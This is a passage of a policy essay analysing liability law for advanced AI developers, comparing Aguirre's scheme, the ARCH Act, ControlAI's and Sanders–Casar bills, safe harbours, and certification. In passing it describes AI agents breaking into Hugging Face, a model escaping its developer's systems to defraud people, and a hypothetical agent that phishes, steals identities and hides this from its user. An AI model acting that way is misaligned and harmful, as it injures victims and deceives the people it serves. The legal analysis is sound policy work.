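A developer will also discount its liability if it doubts that the statute covers its system. If it sees an even chance that a court would find the system outside the definition, its expected cost halves, just as it would with an even chance of repeal. Exempting safer systems gives developers something else to invest in, but an exemption that dangerous systems can qualify for removes the deterrent.

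### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre would apply strict liability only to systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. His Appendix D defines each property and gives examples from early 2025. (GPT-4 and o3 are OpenAI models, and o3 is the later and more capable of the two. MuZero and AlphaFold come from Google DeepMind. MuZero learns to play games, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins.)

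| Property | What counts as strong | Examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Performs tasks of many steps, or takes complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight; or someone could easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, robots, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Has a wide range of uses, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
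| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy and AlphaFold only in intelligence, so their developers would face ordinary liability. None of the examples is listed as strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but o3 comes close, because it is a general model like GPT-4 and customers can make it more autonomous by connecting it to software tools. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre suggests that o3 with such tools may already work at expert level in mathematics, programming and some sciences. Existing products were therefore already very close to his threshold for strict liability when he proposed it.

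Aguirre also defines a much higher standard, "full" AGI, which performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level without help. No single person can do that. A statute would have to choose between the two definitions. Under the higher standard, a company could build a system that hacks as well as any human expert and escape strict liability because the system falls below expert level in law. The lower standard would probably cover agents that companies already sell. Aguirre's liability appendix refers only to systems that are "highly general, capable, and autonomous", which fits either definition.

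Appendix D also sorts systems into five risk tiers, numbered from zero:

- Tier 0 is for systems that are weak in all three properties, and has no requirements.
- Tier 1 is for systems strong in one. Developers can train them freely but may need a safety case before deployment.
- Tier 2 is for systems strong in two. The developer must register with a national authority before training. Before deployment, it needs independent audits and an approved safety case.
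- Tier 3 is for systems strong in all three. The authority must approve a safety and security plan before training begins. Deployment requires a guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level, and a kill switch that nobody can remove.
- Tier 4 is for models above Aguirre's compute caps, which he would prohibit.

These tiers belong to Aguirre's licensing scheme, but they match his liability rule, under which strict liability starts at tier 3. Developers of systems in lower tiers can claim ordinary fault-based liability, and Aguirre expects the claim to be easiest for systems that lack two of the properties.

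Counting properties misses some dangerous systems. Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but he makes this adjustment only for regulation. Under his liability rule, the developer could claim an exemption on either ground, and the victims of an engineered virus would have to prove that the developer was at fault.

### Three other definitions

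The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act has separate tests for the company, the model and the harm. The company must have carried out or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. This figure is in brackets so that each state that adopts the bill can change it. The model must be capable of causing catastrophic harm and able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language, reasoning, analysis or planning. Almost any chatbot meets the two-domain test, and the act does not require autonomy.

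The compute test applies to the company rather than the model, so a large developer's smaller models can count as frontier models. The act does not cover a startup that turns someone else's model into an autonomous agent if the startup has never done such a large training run itself. It also exempts accredited universities. Ball makes a good case for focusing on companies. Developers change their models almost weekly, and he points out that many thresholds written for older training methods would not have covered the first reasoning models, though these were plainly among the most advanced systems.

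Catastrophic harm under the ARCH Act means any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

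The ARCH Act adds up the harm that one developer's models cause over any twelve months, so the deaths and injuries do not have to come from a single event. If a general chatbot's bad medical advice killed two people a week, the total would reach 100 within a year. Adding up harm this way makes the act more of a deterrent than its name suggests, since steady claims drove companies out of the vaccine and aircraft businesses. But the family of the first person to die could not know until the hundredth death whether the act applied.

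ControlAI's British bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. These verbs describe very different levels of ability, from neutralising the army, which would take an extraordinary system, to circumventing the police, which ordinary criminals do every day. The requirement of serious damage to national security narrows the definition, though it is hard to say by how much.

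*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, gives two alternative definitions. One covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The other covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Despite the bill's name, this second definition includes AGI in Aguirre's sense. It may be even broader, because it does not require autonomy or specify which humans to compare systems with. Aguirre avoids the phrase "human-level" because people differ enormously in what they can do.

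### The four tests applied

The table compares AlphaFold with a frontier agent of 2026, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

| Test | Frontier agent | AlphaFold | What needs expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre (lower standard) | Probably covered: autonomous, general and expert at some tasks | Not covered: strong only in intelligence | Whether the agent matches experts across a broad enough range of tasks |
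| ARCH Act | Probably covered | Probably not covered: built for one task, though Google DeepMind probably meets the company test | Whether the model could cause catastrophic harm, if a court has to decide before it does |
| UK bill | Unclear: it can break into computer systems, but defeating the police or the army is much harder | Not covered | Whether it could evade or defeat the authorities badly enough to damage national security |
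| US ban | Arguably covered | Not covered: only one domain | Which humans to compare it with, and how many domains make a broad range |

The tests exclude AlphaFold fairly easily. Their result is least certain for the frontier agent, which is much closer to the kind of system they were written to address. Aguirre estimated in early 2025 that training models such as GPT and Claude took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, so a leading model from 2026 has probably passed the ARCH Act's threshold, though perhaps only its developer knows the exact figure.

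A definition that covers existing agents has a disadvantage for anyone who wants to stop the next generation. A company that is already strictly liable for its current products cannot avoid that liability by cancelling its next model. It would have to withdraw or restrict what it already sells. A more dangerous model would still raise the damages it expects to pay, but the company would already be over the threshold for strict liability.

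### The circular test in the ARCH Act

Section 3(6)(B) of the ARCH Act defines a frontier model partly by its ability to cause catastrophic harm, the same harm that the developer would have to pay for. Any model that causes such harm, for example by killing 100 people, therefore meets this part of the definition, but deciding beforehand whether a model meets it requires a prediction that nobody can check.

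The circularity makes little difference to a victim who sues for damages. If a model shuts down the power grid, its developer cannot argue that the model was incapable of it. The only questions left are whether the company's training run was large enough, whether the model works in two domains and whether it caused the harm. Nor does the circularity weaken deterrence much. A developer that fears a catastrophe knows that the act would apply if one happened, and a developer that expects none isn't worried about damages anyway.

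The circularity matters when someone has to apply the act in advance. The act declares developing and training frontier models abnormally dangerous in themselves, and it lets the attorney general ask for an injunction. A judge asked to stop a training run would have to decide whether an unfinished model would be able to kill 100 people. An insurer setting a premium would face much the same question.

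A legislature could delete section 3(6)(B), but it would be better to replace it with capabilities that evaluators can test, such as breaking into a secured network without human help. Deleting it would not increase the damages developers owe under the act, which covers only catastrophic harm, but it would label every multi-domain model from a large developer "abnormally dangerous".

The exclusion for narrow models also needs correcting. It provides that a model built and used only for a single, well-defined task "is not a high-capability AI model". The act never defines that term, and its main liability rule applies to "frontier" models. A judge would probably understand what the drafters meant, but a claimant could argue that the exclusion does not affect the main rule.

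### Defining a system by its outcome

tsvibt (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, asked which problems with a ban are really dealbreakers, and took the difficulty of defining AGI as an example. Hernández (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, gave a lawyer's answer. Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban as whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernández objects that such a rule cannot apply until the outcome has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Until then, developers have no way of knowing whether they are breaking it.

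tsvibt had noted that the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernández replies that society can survive the resulting mistakes in ordinary cases. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a terrible injustice, but civilization continues. She also knows how companies treat a loosely drawn line, having worked as a corporate lawyer for multinational technology companies. Her example is tax avoidance, where large companies stay within the law and still achieve perhaps 80% of what it was meant to prevent. A ban on AGI that companies could avoid to the same extent would fail.

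She would define the warning signs instead, as nuclear agreements do. They specify 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Comparable thresholds for AI might concern a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or deceive people systematically, though she offers these only as illustrations. If nobody defines such thresholds, she expects legislators to use computing power because it is easy to measure, and companies to design their systems to avoid the limit.

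The task is harder than the nuclear comparison suggests. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and the amount needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. Deception has no comparable unit of measurement. A precise rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the institute's research on this problem, which it calls "governance misspecification", and discusses "frontier AI" and compute thresholds as possible cases. A commenter on Hernández's post gives the example of the former US ban on assault weapons. That law specified models, features and magazines of more than ten rounds, but the commenter notes that more powerful hunting rifles remained legal.

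Another commenter would start with a definition that is broader than necessary and narrow it as scientists learn more. During any wait for an exact definition, the technology gets closer to becoming dangerous and the companies opposed to a ban grow stronger. Hernández agrees that campaigners should not wait for a perfect definition.

Liability law can use a definition that depends on the harm, because courts award damages after the harm has happened. Until then, the developer bears the uncertainty about whether its system is covered, but it knows more about the system than anyone else and can avoid building one that might be. This approach works only for disasters that leave courts able to award damages and a company able to pay them. Bans and injunctions need a test that can be applied before any harm occurs. Criminal penalties do too, partly because American courts can strike down a criminal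 statute that is too vague.

ControlAI's bill partly answers Hernández's objection. It defines superintelligence by outcome, but it also restricts "precursors", the resources, skills and research goals that bring superintelligence closer. The skills are cyberattack, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. The only research goal listed so far is automating AI research, and the bill would prohibit intentional work towards that goal. A developer can tell whether it is automating AI research much more easily than it can predict whether its model could defeat the army.

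The bill covers a lot of ordinary work. It presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever someone's activities produce a "material" improvement in a precursor skill, which is any improvement an expert would consider meaningful. Programming and hacking use many of the same abilities, so a company that released a better coding agent might have to show that it had considered the risk properly and taken the required precautions. The Home Secretary would specify those precautions and could also set numerical thresholds, which would let the definition keep up with the technology but make it depend on a government that does not support the bill.

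A statute also has to specify which activities it covers. Hernández observes that the European Union's AI Act forbids companies from selling or using certain systems but not from building them internally. Aguirre's rule covers the "creation and operation" of a system, and the ARCH Act covers development, training and release. Both could therefore apply to a model that causes harm before its release.

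### Safe harbours and safety cases

In Aguirre's scheme, a safe harbour returns a developer from strict liability to ordinary liability. There are five:

- **Small:** the developer trained and runs the system below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than Aguirre's caps.
- **Weak:** the system performs below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which its developer specifically designed and trained it.
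- **Passive:** it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- **Safe and controllable:** the developer can prove that it is safe, or a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm.

To qualify for one exemption, a developer only has to supply credible estimates of the computing power it used. The other exemptions require a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor.

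Three of the safe harbours, for "weak", "narrow" and "passive" systems, cover AI that lacks intelligence, generality or autonomy, the three properties that together trigger strict liability. If a claimant must prove that a system has all three, the developer of a borderline system has no reason to apply for an exemption, because it can wait and argue in court that one is missing. If strict liability instead applies unless the developer has an approved safety case, the developer has to produce its evidence before anyone is hurt. Aguirre wants the burden to fall on developers, but he leaves it to later standards to settle how courts should treat a developer that never claimed a safe harbour, and a statute should settle this itself.

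The compute exemption is the easiest to check, but it would also become outdated most easily as AI grows more efficient. With Aguirre's caps, the threshold could be as high as 10²⁶ operations in training and 10¹⁹ per second in use. Staying under it is enough to earn the exemption, so a company that built AGI with little enough compute would face only ordinary liability. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would meet the training limit in about two and a half years. Ball puts current efficiency gains at around 400% a year, which would shorten this to about a year and a half. The threshold would have to fall regularly to stay effective.

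A company could try to get around a threshold based on computing power by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and claiming that the small model took little computing power. To prevent this, Aguirre's accounting rules add the computing power used to train the large model to the small one's total.

The "weak" exemption depends on a system's *intended* tasks, so a developer could claim it by describing an ambitious purpose at which the system still falls slightly short of the experts. The "passive" exemption is harder to exploit because the system has to remain passive after modest modification. A chatbot that becomes an agent once a customer connects it to a web browser would not qualify. Aguirre also wants assessors to assume that users will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model.

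The exemption for safe systems largely determines whether the regime prevents AGI. Aguirre thinks today's methods produce systems whose behavior nobody can reliably predict. If he is right, an honest assessor would reject every safety case for AGI built with those methods, and strict liability would still apply. Even a small risk would be hard to call negligible. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected harm of $1 billion, and no current test can measure such a small probability.

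An assessor that approved safety cases easily would reverse this. In the earlier example, strict liability under which every claim succeeded would stop a developer that put the chance of catastrophe above 4%. If the developer had an approved safety case, victims would have to prove fault again, and the developer could cite the approval as evidence of care. If that cut victims' chance of winning to 10%, the threshold would rise to 40%, and a developer that privately put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would go ahead. Easy approvals would be more likely if developers could choose and pay private auditors, because a strict auditor would lose clients.

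The ARCH Act avoids this danger because it doesn't exempt safe systems. A developer that proves its model safe is still strictly liable if the model later causes a catastrophe. But the act gives developers no reason to choose a passive tool over an autonomous agent, other than the lower chance of harm and the uncertain exclusion for single-task models.

### Protection for certified developers

Ball's certification scheme would give certified developers less liability than they would ordinarily face. A certified developer would be protected from claims over misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer that was merely careless would keep this protection unless its certifier withdrew it. A government commission would license the private certifiers and check their work.

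Ball compares advanced AI with electricity and the telephone network. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because the network has too many uses for its owner to answer for them all. He thinks intelligence has even more uses, and that holding a developer responsible for every misuse would make the developer pay for most of what people do. This argument is strong for a model that answers questions, but weaker for an autonomous agent, which, unlike a telephone, can choose the victim and plan the fraud.

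Ball's proposal would still leave developers liable for some harms caused by agents, such as when a model escapes from the company's own systems and defrauds people. They would also seem to remain liable in a case like that of the Australian who only wanted a place in a fitness class, since he did not misuse his agent. The developer would probably argue that giving the agent too much freedom was misuse, so a statute based on the proposal would need to define misuse carefully. Ball also considers a version in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, whatever the claim, including claims over autonomous failures.

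His proposal deters lenient auditing by letting the commission revoke the licence of a certifier that ignores violations, which removes protection from every company it certified. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. The threat is weaker if most of the industry uses the same certifier, because the commission might hesitate to expose all the leading developers to liability at once. The statute would also have to specify whether companies lose protection for the harm that prompted the revocation. If they kept it, the victims of the first disaster would still have no claim for ordinary carelessness.

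Ball is willing to limit the protection, for instance to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage or fewer than a set number of deaths. His scheme could then operate alongside the ARCH Act, and certified developers would still have to pay for catastrophes. Unlimited protection would remove much of the deterrent Aguirre wants to create.

California has now adopted a certification scheme, SB 813, apparently without the legal protection. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version could have protected developers in civil lawsuits over certified models. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the final version on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

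The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. The agency will also set requirements for these organizations' expertise and independence, and convene working groups on safety standards. None of the functions the office lists gives a developer a defence in court. An analysis written for the California State Assembly before the bill passed describes two kinds of audit, one that checks whether a system complies with state law and one that assesses it against an advanced safety standard. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

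An assessment could still matter in a negligence case. A developer could offer a good result as evidence that it took reasonable care, and a claimant could use a bad one to show that the developer knew of a danger. Neither result would affect strict liability. Whether developers will volunteer is a larger question. In Ball's design, protection from lawsuits is the main reason to join and reputation is an additional benefit. California's scheme seems to offer only the reputational benefit.

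## Writing the strict and shared liability rule

Once a legislature has decided which systems to cover, it must set rules for when their developers are liable and how several liable developers divide the damages. It could let judges decide when developers are liable, since courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. This would require no new statute, but the courts' existing test only partly fits AI.

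### The existing test for abnormal danger

American courts take the test from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that each state's courts can follow or ignore. The second version, the Restatement (Second), lists six factors for a judge to weigh. The table applies them to a frontier model that can act as an agent. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run and modify it.)

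| Factor | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Low if the model cannot reach outside systems | Depends on what the company lets its agents reach | High for agents and for models that could help someone make a weapon |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Yes, if a dangerous model escapes | Yes, if agents can reach critical systems | Yes, because so many people can use or misuse the model |
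| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Doubtful, since isolating the model removes much of it | Doubtful, since the company can restrict and watch its agents | Likely, above all for public weights, which nobody can recall |
| Not a matter of common usage | Yes, because few companies can afford it | Yes for unreleased models, less clearly for ordinary agents | Doubtful, because people use such models everywhere |
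| Unsuitable place | Matters little, since software can do harm far from where it runs | Same | Same |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Contested | Contested | Hardest for the claimant, because customers already benefit |

Both training and release pose a difficulty for a claimant. Training is the rarest activity, but its risks are the ones that care can best contain, while release is more dangerous but much closer to common usage.

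The Restatement (Third), as reproduced in teaching materials from Lewis & Clark Law School, reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a factor, so a developer could no longer defend itself by arguing that its models might cure diseases.

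Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues that frontier AI meets both parts of the test. He says that training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is clearly not common. He also finds it hard to deny that it is dangerous to build systems that nobody knows how to make safe and that could plausibly cause more than $500 million of damage. He accepts that courts may be reluctant to put any kind of software development in the same category as blasting.

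Courts would have several reasons not to classify general autonomous AI as abnormally dangerous. The Restatement's commentary treats power lines and gas mains as common usage, even though a single company may run them, because they reach most buildings in a community. A judge could say the same of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The doctrine also requires that the risk remain when *everyone* takes care, and a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking care. American courts refused to treat the sale of handguns as abnormally dangerous partly because the danger lay in what buyers did with them. The doctrine therefore suits an agent that goes wrong by itself better than one that a criminal misuses. It also covers only physical harm, so it probably would not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face.

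Judges have also applied the doctrine sparingly. They often conclude, without much evidence, that reasonable care would be enough. Maine's highest court did not accept strict liability even for blasting until 2009. A developer planning a training run today has little reason to expect a judge to extend the doctrine to AI. Weil himself wants legislation for this reason. He argues that the expectation of liability changes a company's decisions, and that lawsuits may create that expectation too slowly.

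### Whether developers should be strictly liable

Weil's best argument for strict liability is about precautions nobody has invented yet. In a negligence case, the claimant has to identify something the developer should have done. If every known safety technique would have failed, the developer wins, even though it chose to build a system it couldn't make safe. Under strict liability, the developer pays anyway, so it has a reason to look for better techniques or to wait until someone finds them.

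Some people who share Weil's concern about catastrophic AI think blasting is a bad comparison. Explosives have killed people and everyone agrees they are dangerous, but experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. A blaster also imposes risk mostly for its own benefit, whereas advanced AI could benefit society far more widely. These critics add that the other usual comparisons, such as trains and nuclear plants, lack AI's autonomy.

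Autonomy seems to favour strict liability, since a court can't make the agent itself pay. The lack of expert consensus about the risk matters less to a legislature than to a court, where a judge would have to decide which experts to believe before calling the risk "foreseeable". Weil (2025) points out in *The case for AI liability* that liability does not require advance agreement about the size of a risk, because developers pay according to the injuries that occur. A company that is right to think its system harmless will pay little. This approach works only for losses that the company can afford.

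The critics want lawmakers to write specific legal duties for developers and, where nobody acted maliciously, to make the developer prove that it was not at fault. Airlines already face a rule of this kind for passengers' larger injury claims. Shifting the burden of proof would address the problem that the company holds the evidence, and courts have judged technical questions before, including the design of chainsaws. But like any fault-based rule, this one would give a careful developer no reason to stay out of a dangerous activity. More demanding duties could change that. A duty to prove that a system is controllable before training it would stop some projects outright, but it would then be, in effect, a licensing scheme.

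One practical argument for strict liability concerns small claims. Someone who loses $50,000 to a faulty agent is unlikely to pay for a trial about how the developer trained it, even if the developer has the burden of proof. The argument hardly applies to the ARCH Act, which covers only catastrophes, where enough money is at stake to pay for experts.

The usual political objection is that liability stifles innovation. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet made this objection to a bill that only stopped defendants from arguing that an AI had acted autonomously. Section 4 of the ARCH Act rules out the same defence. Weil replies that strict liability should stop only projects that do more harm than good. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they don't have to decide what reasonable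 care means in an unsettled technical field.

His reply assumes that the developer collects most of the benefits. Suppose a project would bring society $100 billion in benefits, of which the developer keeps $20 billion, and would cause $50 billion in expected harm. Society would gain a net $50 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $30 billion and would cancel the project unless it could raise its prices. Weil would correct this with subsidies for the useful kinds of AI, which Congress already funds. A campaigner against AGI might welcome the cancellation, but a legislator who wanted only to make AI safer should count it as a drawback.

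Several proposals take a middle course. The Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended to the US Senate strict liability for developing the most advanced general models and a presumption of negligence, which the developer could rebut, for the level below. Specialized systems would stay under the rules of their own fields. A court would still need to decide which level a model belonged to, but misclassifying a borderline model would matter less than under a rule with a single threshold.

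Rhode Island lawmakers took a different approach in a bill that Weil helped design. He gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities because it judges this the easiest way, and it hides this from the user. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to show what the developer should have done differently. Under the House version of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), the developer would be strictly liable if the model did something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime for a human adult, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have anticipated it.

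Where the tort depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the model had the state of mind a person behaving that way would have had. The developer would have a defence if the model had met the standard expected of a human doing the same job. The court would therefore still consider fault, but would assess the model's conduct instead of the company's. A developer could build AGI without strict liability for its accidents, provided the AGI was as careful as a competent person.

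By contrast, OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for "critical harms". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the limit would apply if developers had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Critical harms include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. These are close to the thresholds at which the ARCH Act would impose strict liability, but SB 3444 would protect a developer that had published the reports and was merely careless.

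### The ARCH Act's liability clauses

Section 5(a) of the ARCH Act avoids the argument about factors by declaring the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law". This declaration may be broader than its drafters intended. The Future of Life Institute's summary describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when" a model causes catastrophic harm, but section 5(a) has no such limit, and section 8 preserves common-law claims.

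Suppose a frontier agent shuts down a hospital's ventilators and three patients die. Three deaths are too few for a claim under the Act, but the families could bring an ordinary common-law claim and argue that the legislature has already settled the hardest question in their case. A legislature that wants liability to discourage AGI should welcome these smaller claims. A legislature that wants to cover only catastrophes should add the words "for the purposes of this Act only".

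Section 5(b) makes a frontier developer liable, regardless of fault, for all catastrophic harm that "a frontier AI model" causes. Section 6 limits this liability to frontier developers in the model's "chain of development". Without that limit, every frontier developer would have to pay for catastrophic harm caused by its rivals' models, because section 5(b) does not require the model to be the developer's own.

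The chain includes the company that trained the base model and any frontier developer that materially improved it or released its weights. If the model was distilled from another, the chain also includes the other model's developer. If a rival copied a company's model by training on its answers without permission, the company could be liable for harm the copy caused, unless the company's contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause (a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible). This gives developers a reason to guard their models' outputs, but it seems harsh on a company that tried to guard them. A drafter could exempt developers that took specified precautions against copying.

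Section 6 exempts everyone else from the act unless they are under common control with the developer. The exemption covers resellers, cloud providers, data suppliers, end users, and companies that deploy the model or build it into products, though other laws still apply to them. The Future of Life Institute's reason is that these businesses have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

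That is true of the model, but a deployer decides what to connect it to. If a power company carelessly gave a chatbot control of its network, the act would make the developer liable for the whole loss and let it seek contribution only from other responsible frontier developers. Any claim by the developer against the power company would have to rest on other state law. The institute's second model bill, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would authorize joint and several liability across the AI value chain, but that liability depends on whether the model was defective. A legislature could combine the two approaches by keeping strict liability for developers and adding a right of contribution against careless deployers.

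The act would apply wherever the harm occurred, if the model was available in the state that passed it. Section 7 overrides contract terms that limit liability or force claimants into arbitration. Courts may refuse to enforce the arbitration provision, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that forbid arbitration of a particular kind of claim. This would matter mainly to victims who were also customers, since bystanders usually haven't agreed to any contract terms.

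Section 7 also voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act. One frontier developer can therefore still make another promise to cover its losses. More seriously, the clause, read literally, would void the developers' insurance, because an insurer is also a person other than a frontier developer and a liability policy is a promise to indemnify. The drafters were presumably thinking of contracts with customers, and a court might read the clause that way, but an insurer facing a billion-dollar claim would have a strong reason to argue for the literal reading. An exception for licensed insurers would remove the doubt.

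### Dividing the loss between developers

Suppose three frontier developers contributed to an agent that causes $3 billion of property damage. Alder trained the base model, Birch trained it further to act on its own, and Cedar adapted it to run chemical plants. Under section 5(c), a court divides responsibility according to how much each company's work on the model's capabilities and deployment caused the harm, and how close that work was to the harm in time and function. The court assigns 60% to Alder ($1.8 billion), 30% to Birch ($0.9 billion) and 10% to Cedar ($0.3 billion), but Birch is insolvent and pays nothing.

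The victims can make Alder pay the full $3 billion. Alder then recovers $0.3 billion from Cedar and bears the remaining $2.7 billion, which is its own share plus Birch's. The act has no rule for dividing an insolvent developer's share. A state's general law on contribution may supply one, but states differ. The table shows what each solvent company would end up paying under different rules.

| Rule for Birch's $0.9 billion | Alder | Cedar | Victims' unpaid loss |
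|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with whoever paid the victims, if that is Alder | $2.7 billion | $0.3 billion | None |
| Stays with whoever paid the victims, if that is Cedar | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion | None |
| Alder and Cedar divide it 6 to 1, like their own shares | $2.57 billion | $0.43 billion | None |
| Each company owes only its own share | $1.8 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion |

If the victims sue Cedar, it pays four times its share simply because they chose it as the defendant. A sentence requiring the court to divide an insolvent developer's share among the others in proportion to their own shares would prevent this without costing the victims anything. The Institute for Law & AI also recommends that Congress adopt joint and several liability, along with some limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities.

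Shared liability gives Alder a reason to refuse its model to a company that takes risks and couldn't pay for the resulting harm. It gives Alder less reason to avoid building the dangerous agent itself, because a company that does all the work in-house has no partner whose share it might have to cover. The rule may therefore do more to limit powerful models to a few companies than to prevent anyone from building them.

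A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company could pay. It is modelled on the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. In the example, rivals that had no involvement with the agent might help cover Birch's share, which would give them a reason to monitor Birch before any harm occurred. The weakness is that Birch would lose no more than before, while its competitors would pay the extra cost. The most cautious of them might leave the field to avoid it.

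### Released weights

The ARCH Act has a separate rule for developers that publish a model's weights. Section 5(d) makes them strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of that model, or of any model derived from it, within five years of release.

The rule for unpublished models in section 5(b) has no five-year limit or foreseeability requirement. If a court treats section 5(d) as an exception to this rule, publishing a model reduces its developer's liability. Suppose a model helps someone cause an epidemic six years after its developer finished it. The developer could owe the full loss if it had offered the model only through its own servers, but would owe nothing under the act if it had published the weights. A developer worried about theft would also have an incentive to publish, since nobody can steal weights that are already public.

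The court might instead decide that section 5(d) adds to section 5(b), but then the five-year limit would have no effect in most cases. The drafters should say which reading they meant.

There is a case for some time limit, because a company that has released its weights cannot withdraw them or monitor their use, and indefinite liability would be hard to insure. Old models may also become less dangerous as defences improve. But instructions for making a pathogen remain usable after five years. Weil, writing about California's bill SB 1047, considered it reasonable to restrict access whenever a developer cannot be confident that its model would not do enormous damage if misused. A legislature applying that view would delete the time limit, or start the five years only when an independent evaluator had found that the model had no capability to do such damage.

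### Criminal users

Many of the worst scenarios involve a person who uses AI to commit a crime. Suppose a terrorist gets past a model's safeguards, uses the model to design a virus and kills 200 people with it. The Rhode Island bill would not make the developer strictly liable, because the user intended the harm. The developer would also not be strictly liable if the user was careless and could have anticipated what the agent would do. The victims could then be left with a negligence claim against a user who has no money.

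The ARCH Act contains no exception for criminal users, but the developer could argue that the terrorist's crime, rather than the model, was the proximate cause of the deaths. Courts sometimes accept that a deliberate crime breaks the connection between the original act and the harm. They are less likely to accept this if the crime was foreseeable, and the developer would presumably have installed safeguards because it foresaw this sort of attack.

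*Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978) is a useful precedent. The Alaska Supreme Court held companies that stored explosives strictly liable for damage to nearby property, even though thieves had deliberately set off the explosives to hide their theft. Someone suing over a stolen or misused model could compare the model to the explosives. The developer would answer that the damage in *Yukon* came from the known danger of explosives, whereas its model supplied information, some of which a terrorist could have found elsewhere.

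Section 4 of the act makes that argument unnecessarily easy for the developer. It rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but does not mention the defence that a person misused it. A judge could infer that the legislature left the second defence in place on purpose. If the legislature wants developers to pay for misuse, it should state that a third party's crime does not relieve a developer of liability when the model materially contributed to the harm. Victims would still have to prove that the model did so.

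The policy question is whether a developer should pay at all for crimes that other people commit with its model. The argument for liability is that the developer can design safeguards, restrict access or decide not to release the model, and victims cannot. But the same is partly true of companies that sell chemicals or computers. A reasonable compromise would apply strict liability to misuse only where the model gave the criminal a capability he could not otherwise have obtained, such as expert help with a pathogen, and leave ordinary fraud to negligence law.

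### Other gaps in the draft

Section 7(a) lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, but the act defines catastrophic harm by totals, such as 100 deaths, that no single person can suffer. A court would probably let each victim sue for their own part of the harm, but a developer with billions at stake would contest that reading.

Even on the generous reading, it is unclear which victims could recover. Suppose a model causes an explosion that kills 120 people, injures 300 and destroys $400 million of property. Only the deaths reach a threshold, so the injured survivors and the property owners might have no claim under the act. The act could solve both problems with one sentence stating that, once the harm passes any threshold, every person whose injury or loss forms part of the same event or twelve-month total may recover for it.

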